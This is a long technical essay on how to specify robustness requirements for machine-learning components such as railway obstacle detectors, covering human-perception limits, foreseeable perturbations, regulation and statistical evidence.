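Models sometimes ranked very differently on the two requirements. Of the seven models tested on CIFAR-10 with JPEG compression, one had the second-smallest drop in accuracy but was the least consistent, keeping only 93.7% of its answers. The tests also showed that ImageNet-C, a common benchmark of altered photographs, leaves out the strongest noise, blur and frost that people tolerate, and that some of its brightness changes are more than people tolerate. A model can therefore score well on ImageNet-C and still fail on images that people find easy.

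### Whether people are the right yardstick

Sensors may detect more or less than people do. A limit based on human perception therefore looks too lenient for an infrared camera, which can detect a warm body in the dark where a person sees nothing. The same limit looks too strict for an ordinary camera pointed at a low sun, which may record a white patch where a driver could still make out a figure.

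The experiment's design partly addresses the concern about weak sensors. Participants judged the same recorded images that the models received, so they did not rely on details the camera had lost. The resulting limit applies to how the component processes an image, and camera quality needs a separate requirement.

Hu and colleagues propose a minimum: a component should withstand at least the changes that people withstand. Engineers with a sensor that outperforms human perception can require more, because the underlying condition concerns the correct output, and a warm body on the track should be detected whether or not people can see it. But the method doesn't work where people can't read the data at all, as with the raw measurements of a laser scanner. Engineers would then need another source for the correct answer, such as the known position of a test dummy.

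I find a different objection harder to answer.

The limit depends on how the experiment was run. Participants had a fifth of a second to spot a car, but a train driver may watch the track for several seconds and tolerate much more change. Hu and colleagues limited the time to make the comparison with models fair, and they say their data apply only to one combination of task, images and transformation. A railway would have to repeat the experiment with participants looking for people on tracks.

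The VIF scale suits changes that weaken the image or add noise to it, such as blur and frost, but not a droplet that covers one person and leaves the rest of the image sharp.

### When the tolerance is too wide

A wider tolerance can make a robustness requirement wrong, even though it seems more cautious because the component must withstand more. Tramèr and colleagues show this with images of handwritten digits. Let ε\*(x) be the size of the smallest change that turns x into a different digit. If a requirement's limit ε is below ε\*(x), it leaves out larger changes that are harmless. If ε is above ε\*(x), it requires the old answer for some images that now show another digit, such as a 3 that has become a 5 after 20 pixels were changed.

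They produced such images automatically by taking a digit, searching the training data for the most similar image of a different digit, and altering the first image towards the second. No pixel could change by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers also edited digits by hand within the same limit. Forty people then labelled altered and unaltered digits. At least 70% of them agreed on a digit other than the original for 37% of the automatic images and 88% of the handmade ones.

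One of the models had a certificate, a proof that it would give 87% of test images their original label under any change up to 0.4. On the 100 automatic images, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it counted the original label as right even when people would label the changed image differently.

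On the automatically generated images that had changed people's answers, a standard model without any protection agreed with people 51% of the time, while a model designed to resist such changes agreed only 8% of the time. Ordinary test scores don't reveal the problem because the test digits are tidy and rarely resemble two digits at once. A model can therefore rely on crude cues, such as the number of bright pixels, which helps to identify an 8 in this collection and remains useful after large changes to the image. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

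By 2020, models had achieved strong robustness of this sort only on images of digits, so the evidence for photographs is indirect. The handmade images also required someone who set out to mislead the model. But the same reasoning applies to the railway. Brightening the image by 10 levels changes it by an ℓ2 distance of 14,400, while erasing the distant person changes it by only 600, so a limit that allows the brightening also allows the erasure. A component that met the requirement everywhere would have to keep reporting a person who was no longer in the image. A requirement that names the perturbation, "brightening by up to 10 levels", avoids this because brightening alone doesn't erase anyone from an ordinary image.

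Training against small pixel changes can also make a model less robust to some harmless changes, even as it makes the model more robust to others. In *Investigating Distributional Robustness*, Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020) used an image generator to alter either coarse features, such as an object's shape, or fine ones, such as texture. They measured how large a change it took to force a chosen wrong answer. For fine features, the average size was 7.4 for a standard ResNet50, and 141 and 102 for two versions trained against pixel changes. For coarse features, it was 89 for the standard model, and 33 and 29 for the other two.

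### Safe and unsafe directions

Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, measure the direction of a change as well as its size. A direction is unsafe at an image x if moving far enough along it changes the correct answer. Nobody knows all the unsafe directions, so they estimate some from training data. If x̃ is a training image with a different label, the line from x to x̃ is an unsafe direction. Let u be that direction, with length 1. Their measure, Projected Displacement, is

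d(x, δ) = max over u of [max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / (½ ‖x̃ − x‖)],

where ⟨δ, u⟩ is how far the change δ moves along u, and ‖x̃ − x‖ is the ℓ2 distance between the two images. A value of 1 means that the change has gone halfway towards an image with a different label.

Suppose x̃ is the only such image and is at a distance of 10. A change of length 4 straight towards it scores 0.8, while a change of length 20 at right angles to that direction scores 0.

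The main test used 5,000 ImageNet photographs and 30 types of corruption, such as noise, blur and snow, at five strengths. Muthukumar and colleagues created unsafe changes by taking the difference between two photographs with different labels. A threshold on Projected Displacement included most of the corruptions and excluded the unsafe changes, which no threshold on the ℓ∞ norm could do. DreamSim, a learnt measure of similarity, did about as well but has to be adjusted to human judgements.

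The separation is imperfect. In one example, four changes to a photograph of a rose hip had the same ℓ∞ norm. Stronger colours scored 0.38, noise 0.82 and motion blur 1.30, and all three images still showed a rose hip. The fourth change altered the correct label and scored 3.16. Muthukumar and colleagues use a threshold of 1, so the harmless blur counts as a threat.

A more serious weakness for safety work is that their unsafe changes replaced the whole picture, which is the easy case. Return to the distant person, whose erasure has an ℓ2 norm of 600. Suppose the nearest training image of an empty track shows a different place and differs by 40 levels at every pixel. Its distance is 40 × 1,440 = 57,600, so the erasure can score at most

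600 / (½ × 57,600) ≈ 0.02.

By this measure, removing the person would be far safer than motion blur. If the training data contained the same view without the person, the score would be 600 / 300 = 2, and the measure would work. A railway could collect such pairs of images with a fixed camera, but it would need them for many places.

Muthukumar and colleagues also tested six models from a public ranking against an attack that excluded changes with a high Projected Displacement. The best model's accuracy under attack rose from 25% to 32%, and another's from 4% to 17%. But removing permitted changes can't lower a model's accuracy under attack, so the rise alone doesn't show that the excluded changes were unsafe.

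### Realistic changes that leave a requirement intact

Image generators let testers describe a change in words. SeFaR, the method of Mozumder and colleagues, starts from a requirement with a condition and a consequence, for example "if a vehicle is close ahead in the same lane, do not accelerate". An expert lists features that don't affect the condition, such as the vehicle's type, its colour and the background. An image-editing model then changes only one of these features. If the driving model met the requirement on the original image, it should also meet it on the altered one.

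When it doesn't, a second model compares the failed images with the originals and looks for what the failures have in common. The next round tests that feature more narrowly. In this way, a general test of vehicle colour led to green, blue and teal, although teal was not on the expert's list.

Mozumder and colleagues applied the method to a driving model trained in a simulator, a NASA rover that detects people and traffic cones, and a model that finds large rocks in images of Mars. They started with 100 images for each requirement and altered each one ten times per feature. According to automatic checks, the condition still held in 93.4% of the altered images on average. The models failed in about 16.3% of the tests. The driving model broke the rule in 39.7% of tests with a green vehicle ahead, 11.3% with a blue one, and 10.5% with a truck. A dust storm made the Mars model miss rocks in 2.4%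 of tests.

The 16.3% failure rate may include some correct responses. The checks flagged about 6.6% of images as no longer meeting the condition, so a "failure" on one of those might be correct. If all of them counted as failures, they would make up roughly two-fifths of the total. The true share is probably smaller, because a manual review of the worst group suggested that the checks flagged too many images. The 16.3% also isn't a failure rate for normal driving, since SeFaR concentrates on features that have already caused problems.

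The method also relies on experts to decide which features are irrelevant. Mozumder and colleagues chose uncontroversial ones for their own tests. Their example of a poor choice is vehicle type in a test of the rule against passing a stopped school bus. If the editing model replaces the bus with an ordinary car, the rule no longer applies, and the test is meaningless.

### Paraphrases, typing errors and layout

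In text, the size of a change is an even poorer guide to whether it alters the meaning. Swapping two neighbouring characters, the ISO/IEC draft's example of a typing error, is harmless in most words but can turn a dose of 15 mg into 51 mg. An extra blank line rarely matters, but a missing line break in a table can attach a dose to the wrong drug. Testers who generate such changes automatically have to preserve the numbers, names and structure that the answer depends on.

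Paraphrases are harder, because every word may change while the meaning stays the same. Language software usually converts a sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that sentences with similar meanings lie close together. A certificate can then cover a region around a sentence. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) describes two problems with this. Most points in such a region don't correspond to any sentence, so the certificate may cover little that a user would write. The region may also include sentences with a different meaning.

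Casadio and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must admit to being a machine when a user asks. A language model rephrased the question "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. If the new sentence's embedding falls inside the certified region, the certificate guarantees a wrong answer, much as it did for the digits. They recommend checking paraphrases with people as well as with automatic measures, and reporting how often sentences with a different meaning fall inside the certified region.

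Medical advice shows how hard it can be to establish that a change is insignificant. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) contains 800 patient descriptions, drawn from existing cases and altered versions of them. Some alterations swapped or removed the patient's gender, some made the language hesitant or colourful, and some turned the description into a conversation or a summary. Four language models and 36 medical students answered three yes-or-no questions about each description: whether the patient could manage at home, should come in, and needed tests or other resources. For each description, every question received three human answers and three answers from each model, giving 7,200 human and 28,800 model answers in total.

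Gourabathina and colleagues report that changes of gender and style affected the models more than the students. Summaries and conversations affected the students more, leading them to recommend fewer resources and more care at home.

The evidence about gender and style depends partly on mutual information, a measure of how well the answer to the original predicts the answer to the altered version. It measures stability poorly here, because a model that always answers "no" never changes its answer but has zero mutual information. A person who answers "yes" to half the cases and changes 10% of the answers, equally in both directions, scores about 0.53 bits. The models almost never recommended care at home and almost always recommended resources, so a low score may reflect how little their answers varied from case to case. The share of changed answers would be easier to interpret.

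It is also unclear whether all the changes were insignificant. Gourabathina and colleagues removed cases involving pregnancy or sex-specific organs, but a patient's sex can affect how likely other diseases are. Hesitant wording may tell a doctor something about the symptoms. The researchers acknowledge that summaries and conversations can hide clinical details, in which case the students may have been right to change their answers. The students also agreed with one another only modestly, so human judgment is a much less certain reference here than it is for cars.

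The four models were GPT-4, two versions of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med. All are now old, so the results can't be carried over to current systems. *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry* (Panda, Bose and Joshi, April 2026) still described the reliability of language models in fields such as psychiatry as unclear.

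## When a change is foreseeable

A change is foreseeable if a competent developer could anticipate it from what people know about the place of use, the sensors and the users. Ice on a railway camera's lens is foreseeable on any line with cold winters. If a heated housing keeps the ice from forming, the change is still foreseeable but not realistic. A change can also be realistic without being foreseeable. Suppose a town replaces the lamps along the line five years after the camera component enters service, and the new lamps flicker at a rate that puts dark bands across the image. The bands are realistic from that day, whether or not any developer thought of them.

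A change can be foreseeable even if it is rare. For example, developers can calculate from the direction of the track when a low sun will shine straight into the lens. If this happens for 10 minutes on 12 days a year at a given place, and trains run 18 hours a day, it takes up 2 of 6,570 operating hours, or 0.03%. A developer who ignored everything rarer than 0.1% would leave out this condition, even though anyone could have predicted it to the minute.

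Poretschkin and colleagues sensibly have developers first examine which types of disturbance they can expect, then estimate how often and how strongly each may occur, and then estimate the damage that an error would cause. Probability therefore affects what developers do about a disturbance they have listed, but it shouldn't determine whether they list it.

### By whom, with what effort and by what date

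A machine-learning engineer may know a lot about image noise but not know that brake dust settles on equipment near the wheels, which a maintenance worker knows from cleaning it off. Shahbeigi and colleagues want domain, sensor and safety experts to draw up the list of conditions together. A competent developer presumably has to ask such people, since otherwise a company could reduce the number of changes that count as "foreseeable" by employing people who know less.

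The effort required also varies. An engineer can find out how often fog occurs on a line by spending an afternoon with weather records, but may need an experiment to find out how an ageing lens affects the image. Shahbeigi and colleagues allow for targeted tests or simulations where nobody knows the effect in advance, but they don't specify how much investigation is enough. The most defensible rule is that effort should grow with the possible harm. The ISO/IEC draft applies this rule to monitoring, where high-risk applications need more frequent assessments.

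The date matters because trains stay in service for decades. Let F(t) be the set of perturbations that a competent developer could foresee at time t with reasonable effort, and R(t) the set of realistic ones at that time. A list drawn up at time t₀ covers at most F(t₀), so in later years the train may meet perturbations in

R(t) \ F(t₀),

the realistic ones that nobody could have foreseen when the list was made. The flickering lamps belong here if nobody had planned them at t₀. Once an operator reports the dark bands, they become foreseeable for every similar train.

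The ISO/IEC draft addresses this by having developers specify the perturbations at the start, set new thresholds if they identify new risks during design, and regularly collect data in operation to recheck the component. A dated record of the conditions that experts considered and rejected would also help after an accident, when almost any cause looks as if someone should have foreseen it.

### What the law expects people to foresee

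Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to identify the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. Providers must also evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, and any further risks that monitoring reveals after the system is on the market. The duty lasts for the system's whole life, so it also covers risks that were not foreseeable when the system was sold.

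Article 15, which contains the robustness requirement, refers instead to errors, faults and inconsistencies that "may occur" in the system or its environment. This wording is closer to "realistic" than to "foreseeable". The Act affects trains, cars and aircraft only indirectly, because the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when writing the technical rules for those sectors.

A provider can foresee a risk more easily than the perturbation behind it. It may correctly record that the component could miss people in poor visibility without ever thinking of steam from a heritage locomotive. Testers then have no reason to produce images with steam.

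The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) covers automated lane keeping systems, which control a car's steering and speed for long periods without a command from the driver. Such a system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Guidance annexed to the regulation makes "preventable" measurable for a few traffic situations, such as another car cutting in. It compares the system with a model of an attentive driver who takes 0.4 seconds to perceive a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The guidance has no comparable model for judging whether a collision is "foreseeable".

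The driver and the developer also foresee different things. A driver may see a car drifting towards the lane marking and expect it to cut in a second later, while a developer has to anticipate, perhaps years earlier, that salt will cloud the camera lens. Developers therefore can't derive a list of perturbations from the comparison with a driver, but the comparison makes leaving one out harder to excuse. If an attentive driver would have avoided a collision, the manufacturer can hardly defend the system by pointing to salt on the lens.

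The legal duty also applies to the whole vehicle. When mud completely covers the lens, the vehicle can still detect that the camera is blocked and stop. The collision is therefore still preventable, even though no reasonable robustness requirement would include this case.

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, countries voted on identical rules under two international agreements, and a UN official expected them to enter into force in January 2027. The United Nations (2026) received the draft for one agreement on 28 July and set a six-month period for objections, which the rules still had to pass.

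The central principle of the new rules is instead freedom from unreasonable risk, with safety at least at the level of a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The older phrase "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" may survive within this principle. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* uses it to summarise the safety objective, but a vendor's summary is weak evidence of a regulation's wording. "Foreseeable" has a clearer role in the rules on misuse. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) gives the example of disabling the manual controls while the automated system is driving.

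Manufacturers will have considerable freedom in making the comparison with a driver. A proposed clarification in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept and calls for manufacturers to explain how they apply it, with no single approach presumed better than the others. Two manufacturers could therefore reach different conclusions about the same foggy conditions.

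The draft rules are more specific about the conditions of use. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must define the operational design domain, including weather and lighting. They must also investigate safety-relevant occurrences on the road and use the findings to refine their list of hazards.

Other texts cover a wider range of conditions. UN Regulation 171, on driver assistance, describes fully automated systems as able to manage all driving situations "reasonably expected" within their domain (in the version on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database). *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), covers normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, and "other adverse conditions". Read literally, the last phrase includes conditions that nobody could foresee.

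### Working down from the domain

The ISO/IEC draft describes two ways to make a list of perturbations. In the top-down process, developers start with the intended domain and divide it into parts. The draft's example divides the environment of an autonomous vehicle into weather, lighting and road conditions. For a train, developers might then divide weather into rain, fog and snow, and rain into drops in the air and drops on the lens. The draft recommends this process at the start of a project, when developers do not yet have a system in service whose failures they could use to make the list.

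A breakdown of the environment easily misses what happens inside the camera. CV-HAZOP, the checklist from which Hu and colleagues chose their perturbations, addresses this by following the light from its source to the algorithm. Oliver Zendel and others at the Austrian Institute of Technology published it in 2015, adapting a method that chemical engineers use to look for hazards in a plant. Experts take each part of the path, list its parameters, and combine each parameter with guide words such as "more", "less" and "other than". For each combination they ask what it could mean physically and how it could mislead the algorithm. Applied to the railway, a few entries might look like this:

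| Part of the path | Parameter | Guide word | Possible perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light source | Intensity | More | Low sun shining into the lens |
| Air | Transparency | Less | Fog, smoke or steam |
| Object | Reflection | Other than | A wet rail that reflects a signal lamp |
| Camera optics | Clear area of the lens | Part of | A droplet over one corner |
| Camera electronics | Noise | More | Grain in an image taken at dusk |

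The guide words make the experts ask questions they might have skipped. Ten parameters and eight guide words give 80 questions, and an assessor can check that the experts answered all of them. The answers still depend on what the experts know. For example, everyone will think of fog when asked about "less transparency", but only someone who remembers the heritage locomotive will think of steam.

### Situation coverage, step by step

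Shahbeigi and colleagues combine a list of sensor faults with a grid of situations. They start from an earlier catalogue of thirty noise factors for car cameras, whose compilers drew on practical experience and consulted experts. The factors fall into five groups: differences between manufactured units, change over time, usage, environment, and interaction with other systems.

In the first stage, experts decide which factors matter for the task. They consider whether each factor changes the brightness of pixels, their position or both. They drop factors that only slow the camera down or make it lose frames, reasoning that these don't affect the content of an image. This is reasonable for a component that judges single images, but lost frames could still cause problems for a train that combines successive images.

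The experts then give each remaining factor two or three states, such as "normal", "low" and "high". They also note which factors tend to occur together, for example a collision with the vehicle and a misplaced sensor.

In the second stage, the method forms every combination of states within a group, then removes the combinations that the dependencies rule out. The third column below is the product of the listed states before any combinations are removed.

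| Group | Factors | All combinations | Rows kept | Example of a factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between units | 5 | 72 | 72 | Misaligned lens |
| Change over time | 4 | 36 | 36 | Ageing electronics |
| Usage | 6 | 144 | 108 | Scratched lens |
| Environment | 3 | 12 | 12 | Low light |
| System interaction | 4 | 24 | 24 | Distortion by the windscreen |
| Total | 22 | 288 | 252 | |

The dependencies remove only 36 rows, all in the usage group. The list of factors contains four dependencies, but the 108 rows fit a grid that strictly applies only one of them, which rules out a collision without a misplaced sensor. The published part of the grid includes a row with a scratch but no obstruction, although the two are listed as factors that "often occur together". That may be the right choice, since such factors can still occur separately.

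In the third stage, each row becomes a condition in a requirement, for example that the system must detect pedestrians when the lens is slightly scratched and everything else is normal.

Combining factors only within a group leaves out a scratched lens in low light, because scratches belong to usage and low light to environment. Headlamps at night may scatter on exactly such scratches. A different selection would cover these cases. The 22 factors have 30 faulty states between them. A list with one fault-free row, every single fault and every pair of faults in different factors would have

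1 + 30 + 427 = 458 rows

before removing impossible ones. It would include all pairs across groups, at the price of omitting combinations of three or more faults. The ISO/IEC draft requires testers to examine perturbations separately where possible and then in "meaningful combinations". It leaves them to decide which combinations are meaningful.

Even with 252 rows, a separate limit for each would require about 6.7 million test images at the precision set for the aircraft sign detector.

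The list itself has a more serious gap. None of the 22 factors is rain or fog, though "obstructions" or "contaminants" could include drops on the lens. The method deals with the camera, so rain or fog in the air has to come from another list. Shahbeigi and colleagues also point out that the original catalogue omits special cases such as reflections that create ghost images, which a train could well encounter when passing a glass-fronted station.

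The results so far are the factor table, the grid sizes and a template for requirements. Shahbeigi and colleagues haven't used the method to test a detector, and they assume for illustration that experts were consulted. It is not yet known whether the grid finds failures that a simpler list would miss.

### Working up from failures

In the bottom-up process, developers begin with perturbations that have appeared in real data. The ISO/IEC draft gives the example of collecting failures from the field to identify unknown categories of perturbation. Developers can also start before deployment by studying how the component produces its outputs.

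Poretschkin and colleagues describe an image classifier for distinguishing ships from other objects. An analysis of which parts of the image influenced its answer showed that it relied on the wave pattern, not the ship. The developers retrained it on images with more varied waves. An expert starting from the domain might have listed waves under weather but would have had little reason to prioritize them. SeFaR found its driving model's trouble with teal vehicles in the same way.

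For applications in open environments, where a review of the data can never be conclusive, Poretschkin and colleagues require a strategy for handling new scenarios and inputs in operation, such as logging them. If the component itself decides what to log, it can leave out its own failures, because a detector that misses a person because of steam may not mark the image as unusual. The signal to log the image then has to come from another source, such as a driver who brakes or a second sensor that detects the person.

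### Foreseeable and insignificant are separate conditions

A change can meet either condition without the other. The table assumes a component whose task is to mark the people visible in an image.

| Case | Example | Who has to deal with it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable and insignificant | Image noise at dusk | The component, under a robustness requirement |
| Foreseeable but significant | Fog hides a person completely | The train, by slowing down or using another sensor |
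| Insignificant but not expected without an attacker | Pixel changes that someone has computed to make the model miss a clearly visible person | Security engineers, if an attack is plausible |
| Neither | An intruder replaces the live image with one of an empty track | Security engineers, by protecting the camera's connection |

The fog is significant because the component marks only visible people. The same fog would be insignificant for a component that reports whether anyone is on the track.

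Whether the two cases with an attacker are foreseeable depends on where the system is used. Researchers have published many methods for computing adversarial examples, so any competent developer knows that they exist. But they are foreseeable on a particular railway only if someone has the access and the motive to use them there. Poretschkin and colleagues consider adversarial examples especially relevant for applications that the public can reach, including surveillance cameras. Shahbeigi and colleagues list malicious attacks among their noise factors, and the ISO/IEC draft counts adversarial robustness as robustness within the domain, but Schnitzer and colleagues excluded attacks for their train. These positions are compatible if foreseeability depends on what is known about each system's users and surroundings.

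### Why no list can be shown complete

The methods for listing perturbations can't prove that no others exist. For example, a breakdown into weather, lighting and road conditions can cover every combination of the three and still omit brake dust. Poretschkin and colleagues suggest dividing a simple input space into a grid and checking that each cell contains data. This check can show that the data cover the chosen attributes, but it can't detect a missing attribute.

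ISO 21448, the 2022 standard on functional insufficiencies in cars, allows for this limit. It uses the term "triggering condition" for a condition in a scenario that sets off hazardous behaviour, such as a low sun that blinds a camera. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Engineers look for triggering conditions by analysis, test the known hazardous scenarios, and improve the system or restrict its use until the remaining risk is acceptable. For unknown hazardous scenarios, they need evidence that these are rare enough, which can come from extended driving under conditions that nobody selected to match the list.

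The amount of driving follows from the usual calculation for rare events. If hazardous events occur independently at a constant rate λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the rate is below λ after a test without any such event, engineers need

T ≈ 3 / λ hours.

For the railway limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour at safety integrity level 1, that is 300,000 hours. A hundred trains, each running 6,570 hours a year, would need about five and a half months. At level 4, where the limit is 10⁻⁸ per hour, they would need about 450 years. Driving can therefore support a modest claim about unknown conditions but not a very strong one, for which engineers have to rely on other sensors, lower speeds or a narrower domain.

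Field data also allow a rough estimate of how incomplete the list is. Under a rule that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, the probability that the next observation is of a new type is about the number of types seen exactly once divided by the number of observations. If engineers examine 400 randomly chosen disturbances from the railway and find six types that appear only once, the probability that the next disturbance is of a new type is about 6/400, or 1.5%. The estimate doesn't indicate how dangerous the new type would be. It is also too low if the engineers only see disturbances that somebody noticed, because their data then omit the unnoticed failures they most need to find.

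Both calculations assume that the place of use stays the same. When the town changes its lamps, the old hours and the old sample no longer fully match the railway's conditions. ISO 21448 therefore also covers operation, during which engineers watch for new triggering conditions and add them to the known ones. Regulators are still discussing how to use this approach for automated driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a UN working group that meets in The Hague in December 2026 has the subject of ISO 21448 on its agenda, along with assessments based on a competent and careful driver.

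## How large a change must be tolerated

A robustness requirement needs a number for the strongest rain, noise or blur that the component must withstand. Engineers can take this number from measurements of the sensor, from records of how often the weather exceeds a given severity, from the limit of human performance, or from a margin that their field adds by convention. These methods can give very different limits for the same camera, so a requirement should include the source of its limit.

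### Measured noise and wear

Sensor noise is the easiest case, because an engineer can measure it in a laboratory. For the railway camera, the engineer could photograph a plain grey card several hundred times in light as dim as dusk and calculate how much each pixel varies between pictures. Suppose the standard deviation, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, is 4 for a new camera and 6 for one that has spent ten years on a train. The requirement should then cover noise with a standard deviation of up to 6, since a limit based on the new camera would be too low for most of the camera's life.

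Aviation offers a real case with simpler sensors. In a project called ForMuLA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the supplier Collins Aerospace studied a neural network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing will last. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* describes how they used formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about a program, to check the network's stability and robustness. In simplified form, a stability requirement for such a network is

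|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ε whenever |xᵢ′ − xᵢ| ≤ δᵢ for every input i,

where f(x) is the estimated remaining life, δᵢ is the largest error expected in input i, and ε is the largest acceptable change in the estimate.

*Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2023) checks requirements of this kind in two steps. One calculates bounds that contain every possible output, and the other uses simulation to search for a violation. The paper checks them around the points of a test dataset, so a proof covers only inputs near those points. The proof also takes δ as given, so its relevance to a real aircraft depends on how well δ matches the sensors.

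Collins Aerospace also contributed the bearing estimator to an annual contest for programs that prove properties of neural networks. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), this benchmark has three networks with 400 to 800 inputs, which are sensor readings at successive moments. Its tests change 2 to 16 inputs by 5% to 40%. This wide range is useful for comparing verification programs, but a requirement for one aircraft should reflect the error of its own sensor. If the installed sensor is accurate to 7% at the end of its life, a proof for changes of 5% is too weak, and one for changes of 40% is far stricter than necessary.

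The number of changed inputs matters too. The benchmark's sixteen changed inputs are at most 4% of the total. That may suit brief, isolated errors, but a drifting sensor shifts all its readings in the time window. With 20 readings per sensor in the window, one drifting sensor would change more inputs than the benchmark does.

A single limit also ignores how often each error occurs. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, replace it with a probability distribution, which can differ from one input to the next. A temperature sensor may be noisier in heat than in cold, for example, and a percentage can't fall below zero. Let L be 1 if a perturbation x′ changes the component's answer and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of a changed answer at x is then

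P(x) = ∫ L(x, x′) pₓ(x′) dx′,

where pₓ is the distribution of perturbations at x. (The published formula also divides by the integral of L, which would not give a probability, but the sampling procedure in the same paper estimates the version above.) The procedure draws many perturbations from pₓ, runs the component on each and counts the changed answers.

Scher and Trügler drew 10,000 perturbations for each test point in two small standard datasets and compared the results with a common shortcut, the distance to the nearest input that gets a different answer. The two methods ranked some predictions differently. This can happen when one point is close to a wrong answer in a single unlikely direction, while another is further away but surrounded by wrong answers.

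The procedure works only with few inputs, because the number of samples needed grows too fast as inputs are added. An image, with millions of pixel values, has too many. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) similarly suggests that, for aircraft, highly critical functions could start with networks that take a small number of sensor inputs, each with a stated minimum and maximum, but not with networks that take images.

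### How often the weather is worse

For rain and fog, engineers can set the limit from records of how often each intensity occurs. They choose a small probability p and look up the intensity that the weather exceeds only that often. Choosing p is the difficult step, and a round figure such as 1% is hard to defend without a calculation.

The tolerable hazard rate provides one. Suppose that somebody is on the track within a train's braking distance once in 10,000 operating hours. Assume the worst about weather beyond the limit: the component always misses the person and the train doesn't slow down. If the railway allows such cases a tenth of the rate for safety integrity level 1, or 10⁻⁶ per hour, then

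p ≤ 10⁻⁶ / 10⁻⁴ = 1%.

At level 4, the same calculation gives p ≤ 0.001%, or one hour in about 11 years. Few weather stations have records long enough to determine such a limit directly. The engineers would have to extrapolate from milder weather or, more sensibly, stop assuming that the train does nothing. The calculation also assumes that people are no more likely to be on the track in bad weather than in good.

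Estimating even a 1% limit takes more data than it seems to. One per cent of a year is 88 hours, but fog lasts for hours at a time, so those hours may come from only 15 or so mornings, and one unusual autumn could move the limit considerably. The weather station may also be several kilometres from the line and miss fog that collects in a cutting. Scher and Trügler illustrate the gap between coarse weather data and local conditions with a model for the airport at Graz in Austria, which has to infer whether local visibility is above or below 10 kilometres from ten weather variables on a grid with cells of 25 by 25 kilometres.

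Carmakers use the same approach for traffic. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework* derives "reasonably foreseeable" ranges from recordings of real traffic. For a car cutting in, engineers measure quantities such as the gap, the difference in speed and the sideways speed, then fit statistical distributions to them. Values within a chosen probability count as foreseeable. The engineers then use a driver model to determine which of the resulting collisions were preventable, as under UN Regulation No 157. ISO 34502 (2022), a standard for testing automated driving on motorways, has a similar structure. Both documents treat disturbances of perception, such as rain, separately from those caused by traffic.

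Setting a range for each quantity separately can be misleading. If three independent quantities each have a range that covers 99% of cases, all three are within range in only 0.99³, or about 97%, of cases. If the quantities are related, the ranges can also include combinations that rarely occur, such as a very short gap with a very large difference in speed.

### Human limits and conventional margins

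Hu and colleagues measured the range of changes that people tolerate when recognising cars. Such a range sets a limit without weather records, but it doesn't show whether those conditions occur. If people can still recognise a person in rain of 60 millimetres an hour, but rain on the line never exceeds 25, requiring the system to tolerate rain between 25 and 60 doesn't make it safer. The human limit is most useful where the recorded weather includes conditions too severe for an image to show what the system must recognise.

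Margins set by convention are sound when they cover a known uncertainty. For example, if the operational design domain includes rain up to 10 millimetres an hour, and the rain gauge may read 20% too low, a reading of 10 could mean actual rainfall of 12.5. Testing up to 12.5 is a reasonable precaution. Aviation software has a related tradition of testing programs with abnormal inputs, which Cofer compares to testing a network near the boundary of its operational design domain.

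A tolerance is poorly chosen when it is adopted because other researchers use it or because it makes a test suitably difficult. One image benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* lets each colour value of a pixel change by 1/255, a single brightness level. Its creators excluded images for which an attack succeeded and those for which a simple method could prove stability. Another benchmark tests a network that predicts how to run a power grid. Its creators adjusted both the size of the perturbations and the permitted violation according to whether a standard attack could easily find a failure. They acknowledge that the perturbations do not exactly match physical laws.

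These choices make sense in a contest, because problems that are too easy don't distinguish between entrants. In a safety requirement, they would be circular, like calling a scratch "low" because the component tolerates it.

### A worked example: fog

Fog has a physical scale, so it is possible to calculate how much of a person remains visible. The share of contrast that survives over a distance d is

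C / C₀ = exp(−3.912 d / V),

where V is the visibility, defined here as the distance at which 2% of the contrast remains. The constant is the natural logarithm of 50, because 2% is one fiftieth.

For a person 60 metres away, a visibility of 200 metres leaves

exp(−3.912 × 60 / 200) ≈ 31%

of the contrast, and a visibility of 50 metres leaves about 0.9%. If the person is 100 brightness levels darker than the background in clear air, the difference is 31 levels in the first fog and 0.9 in the second. A difference of 31 levels is easy to see and well above the noise of the camera in the earlier example. A difference of 0.9 levels is smaller than one step of the scale, so little or nothing of the person remains in the image.

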